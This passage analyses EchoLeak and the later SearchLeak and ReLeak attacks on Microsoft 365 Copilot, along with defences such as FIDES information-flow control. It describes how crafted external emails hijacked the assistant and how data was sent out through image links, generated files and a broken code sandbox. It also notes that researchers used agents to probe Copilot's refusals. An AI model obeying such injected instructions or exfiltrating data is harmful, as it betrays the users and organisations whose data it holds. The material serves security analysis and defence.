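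Microsoft and NIST also both rated the attack as requiring no user interaction ("zero-click"), which is debatable because the employee had to ask Copilot a question. Under CVSS, user interaction is required if anyone other than the attacker must take part, so a strict reader could conclude that this attack requires it. Changing that one input would lower each score by about a point, Microsoft's to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5.

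Automated ratings are an even poorer guide. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, gave EchoLeak less than half a per cent in July 2025. By November 2026 the estimate was about 7 per cent, higher than for 94 per cent of catalogued flaws, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer eighteen months earlier.

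### Use of the term since

Few later works use "LLM scope violation" as a category. The clearest exception is *The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026), which lists it as a vulnerability class in a table and devotes a section to EchoLeak. Its account is unreliable. The paper wrongly states that the exploit was "used for mass-scale data exfiltration" and that the attacker, rather than the employee, asks the question that makes Copilot retrieve the email. The remedy it lists for the class is a stricter browser policy, which could stop the secret from leaving but not the scope violation itself.

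Reddy and Gujral also give the term a column in their table of defences, though their title and most of their argument are about prompt injection. Other researchers have classified EchoLeak without using the term. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts it under indirect injection combined with privileged connectors, the links that give an assistant access to company data. The paper lists it alongside ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. In ShadowLeak, a crafted email made the agent search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's company might see no trace of it.

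*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) sorts incidents with separate markers for attacks that override a model's core directives, harmful content and data exfiltration. EchoLeak gets only the data exfiltration marker. This records what happened to the data but not how the attacker gained control, which Aim wanted the term "LLM scope violation" to describe.

Practitioners' lists haven't adopted the term either. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published that December as a separate list for AI agents, gives EchoLeak as an example of its first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack". Ravia wanted a category narrower than prompt injection, but this one covers any attack that redirects an agent, whether or not it touches trusted data. The document also describes the incidents behind the list as "lived experience" rather than theoretical risks,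 although EchoLeak has no known victims. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, doesn't appear to have an entry for scope violations.

OWASP revised its main list of risks for LLM applications in August 2026. None of the ten categories in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* is scope violation. Prompt injection stayed in first place, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Practitioners kept it there even though recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

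The name EchoLeak has lasted much better than the term "LLM scope violation". Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page that tracks mentions of the flaw, shows people still posting about it on social media in late 2026. Several of the posts shown describe it as prompt injection, one calls it an "attack in the wild", and none mentions a scope violation. Most of these posts reached no more than a few hundred people, so they are weak evidence of how specialists talk.

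## What EchoLeak was taken to show about AI assistants

Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before the public heard of it, so discussion soon turned to whether other assistants, and later versions of Copilot, would leak in the same way. Adir Gruss of Aim called for a redesign of AI agents, and his company offered a filter that customers could use immediately. Simon Willison and Bruce Schneier doubted that any filter would be enough. Two more disclosures in 2026 make it possible to compare these views with what later happened to Copilot.

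### Redesign or filter

Gruss told Fortune that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He thought the lasting fix was a new design that separates the two, with extra controls until someone builds it.

Aim's guardrail against scope violations was one of those controls, and Ravia wrote that it could protect all agents and RAG applications. That fits Gruss's view, since a company that already uses an assistant can't wait for a redesign. But Aim was selling this temporary remedy and had published no test results for it.

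Willison (2025) and Schneier trace the weakness to the models themselves, so a filter leaves it in place and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stopped 99 per cent of malicious emails and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 69 would have a better than even chance of getting one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and a burst of strange emails might attract attention, but sending them costs almost nothing.

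Aim and Willison disagree about what a company should do in the meantime. Aim would leave Copilot's access to outside email and internal files as it is and add a guardrail. Willison would remove part of the lethal trifecta, such as the assistant's ways of sending data out.

Microsoft's position, published in July 2025, is closer to Willison's than to Aim's. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models and says that detecting it with certainty is an unsolved research problem. It tries to make injections less likely to work. One method, Spotlighting, marks outside text, for instance by putting a special character between all the words, and tells the model not to obey anything marked that way. Microsoft also blocks routes through which data could leave, in case an injection succeeds.

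Microsoft compares this approach to stack canaries, which it gives as an example of a measure that keeps a bug from becoming a usable attack. Ravia had instead cited them to argue for narrower categories. After Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that technique. It says that it also looks for variants after each such report, a promise that later events could test.

### SearchLeak

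In June 2026 the data security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way of stealing data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and login codes among the data at risk. To start the attack, an employee had to click a crafted link. Copilot applied a safeguard to its output too late, and the data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

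Whether this was an LLM scope violation is debatable. The link came from an attacker and the employee never agreed to the theft, so the wording of Aim's definition seems to cover the case. Aim's practical test, whether a text came from outside the organisation, is harder to apply. If Copilot receives the contents of a link as the employee's own request, its records show a trusted user asking for trusted data. A guardrail that looks for outside documents referring to internal ones would find no outside document.

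### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as a return to the same product a year later. Like EchoLeak, each attack began with an email from outside the company that Copilot retrieved when an employee asked an ordinary work question, but the three differed in how they got the data out. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

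The first, CVE-2026-124115, used an image in Copilot's answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically through Bing, and Microsoft's servers passed the request, with the data in it, to an outside server. EchoLeak had used the same route, but through Teams instead of Bing. The list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing.

In CVE-2026-124132, Copilot could save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's own background processing of the file then sent the data out, and an employee would have seen no sign of this in the chat window. According to Antipov (2026), *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), the data went out in the team's tests between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee opened the document.

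The last attack, CVE-2026-78501, used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. The researchers broke that isolation, and the code sent data directly to an outside server.

Microsoft first rated this third flaw 7.4 out of 10, then raised the score to 8.6. The CVSS formula gives those two scores if the scope is "changed", only confidentiality is affected, and the assessor at first counts the employee's question as user interaction but later does not. Other inputs could give the same scores, but the revision may reflect the uncertainty about what counts as "zero-click", which also affected EchoLeak's score.

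Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on September 17, the generated files on November 11 and the image route on November 15. The slowest fix took less than four months, slightly less time than the fix for EchoLeak. As with EchoLeak, customers had nothing to install.

Finding EchoLeak took the team three months of reverse-engineering. For ReLeak, Antipov reports, the researchers directed AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. Attackers can use such agents too, which strengthens Willison's point about repeated attempts.

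Faisal quotes Cato as concluding that "too little progress has been made". The evidence supports this for the underlying weakness, because Copilot still treated instructions in a stranger's email as part of its task. It also casts doubt on Microsoft's promise about variants, because images carried data out again, as they had in Rehberger's attack and in EchoLeak. The other two routes are less clearly a failure to learn from EchoLeak, because they came with new abilities to create files and run code. Cato also sells AI security products, so it has the same incentive Aim had to find existing protections inadequate.

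ReLeak supports Willison's and Schneier's doubts about Microsoft's filters, and Gruss's belief that controls alone wouldn't remove the fault. It doesn't test Aim's claim about its own guardrail, because Copilot was using a different one.

Cato knew of no real attacks or harmed customers. ReLeak, like EchoLeak, was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft closed the routes before anyone was known to have abused them. Such demonstrations show that a theft was possible, but they are poor evidence of how often thefts happen, because researchers publish the attempts that succeed. The AI agents analysed refusals, which suggests that Copilot resisted some of the attempts. A filter that fails against a determined team may still stop many cruder attacks.

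All three ReLeak attacks fit Aim's definition of a scope violation. Yet the one-sentence summary that Cato published with Simonovich's article attributes the theft to "prompt injection", and neither Antipov nor Faisal uses the narrower term "scope violation". The summary is weak evidence that the team has abandoned the term, but Cato evidently didn't need it to introduce the sequel to EchoLeak.

### A rule outside the model

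The redesign that Gruss wanted already existed in outline. In May 2025, the month Microsoft finished its EchoLeak patch, a group of Microsoft researchers published one version of it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES, which restricts what can happen after a prompt injection succeeds but does not make the model itself less susceptible to one.

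Suppose an email from outside and an internal price list both enter an assistant's context. Software outside the model labels the email untrusted and the price list confidential. Anything the model writes inherits both labels, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it. If the model generates a request to send a message to an outside address, the software blocks it because it carries both labels. The software doesn't have to judge whether the email is an attack, so wording an attack to look harmless doesn't get around the block.

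FIDES divides this into two rules, which a developer can use together or separately. The first allows an agent to take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the request is trusted, which would also stop an injected web page from making an agent delete a file. The second allows data to go only to people allowed to read it. A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers, and when the model combines two documents, only people in both sets may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read the other, only B and C may read a summary of both.

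The second rule can prevent leaks even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't entitled to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex first.

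An assistant that followed the first rule strictly would be nearly useless, because reading a single outside email would taint the rest of the conversation. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the main model, which sees only a placeholder. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers questions about it. For example, the main model can ask whether any of three emails requests a meeting and require a yes or no answer, which leaves an attacker one bit of influence. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and the names, which go into the calendar without the main model reading them. An attacker could still make the second model give a wrong answer, so false summaries remain possible.

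Google DeepMind's CaMeL also separates planning from reading. Its main model turns the user's request into a program before reading any outside content, and the software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from.

Such a system might not have stopped EchoLeak. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, the rules apply when the agent calls a tool, and showing the user an answer doesn't count as a consequential action. EchoLeak's data left through an image in an answer. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can check answers too, and Microsoft suggests treating a link in an answer as a public channel unless it leads to an approved host. But EchoLeak and the first ReLeak attack both went through Microsoft's own servers, and an approved list that included those servers would have let the data out, as the browser's policy did.

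The other ReLeak attacks raise the same difficulty. Saving a file to the employee's own storage looks like an internal action, and a sandbox with no network connection looks like a safe place to run code. The second rule would have stopped these leaks only if its designers had known that data could escape by those routes. The first rule is more robust here if its designers treat creating a file or running code as consequential. It would then forbid both while the request depended on untrusted text, though it would also forbid many harmless requests.

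### How much usefulness the rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without any rules, an ordinary agent carried out the attacker's instructions 152 times, and FIDES with its rules switched off did so 21 times. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either agent, excluding cases the researchers removed because they thought the benchmark had scored them wrongly.

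The rules reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion was about 84 per cent with no rules, 42 per cent for an ordinary agent with the rules, and 50 per cent with FIDES. The placeholders and second model in FIDES therefore recovered only part of the loss.

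Some of the loss is probably due to the model. GPT-4o often confused the placeholders or made needless requests, and when the researchers switched to o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models are old as of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. But many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the first rule is meant to prevent. A better model can't resolve that conflict, so someone has to decide whether to trust the file.

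No attack succeeded in the test, but the researchers used one type of attack, and they labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. The test therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right. A company would have to label its own mailboxes, files and applications without knowing where an attack would come from.

### What was in use by late 2026

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, included FIDES as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a command window, also has an experimental version of FIDES, though it doesn't yet cover every tool. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor its account of the coding assistant mentions adding FIDES to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

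If a developer forgets to label a source, the version in Agent Framework treats that source as trusted and public, so an overlooked mailbox would get no protection. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. Microsoft's general guidance, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists information-flow control as one of ten recommended measures and warns that no single one is sufficient.

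For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft describes classifiers at several layers, along with measures to limit the damage when an injection gets past them. The filter that quarantines suspicious emails before they reach the mailbox has been on by default since early July 2026 for customers with certain higher-tier licences, according to a Microsoft notice (2026).

Another new control, which relies less on detection, lets an administrator stop Copilot from using email from outside the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) links this protection directly to EchoLeak. The control checks the sender's domain, so an attacker can't get round it by rewording the message. The fact that it is new also supports Ravia's statement that no setting would have prevented EchoLeak, rather than Aim's other claim that customers could already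 have told Copilot to ignore outside email.

The control is a blunter version of the separation that Reddy and Gujral proposed. It excludes outside email from every question, whereas their version would allow it when the user asks. It was still in preview in July 2026, and itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, which reproduces Microsoft's notice to customers, describes it as off by default. If a company switches it on, Copilot can no longer summarise a customer's complaint or find a supplier's last offer in the mailbox.
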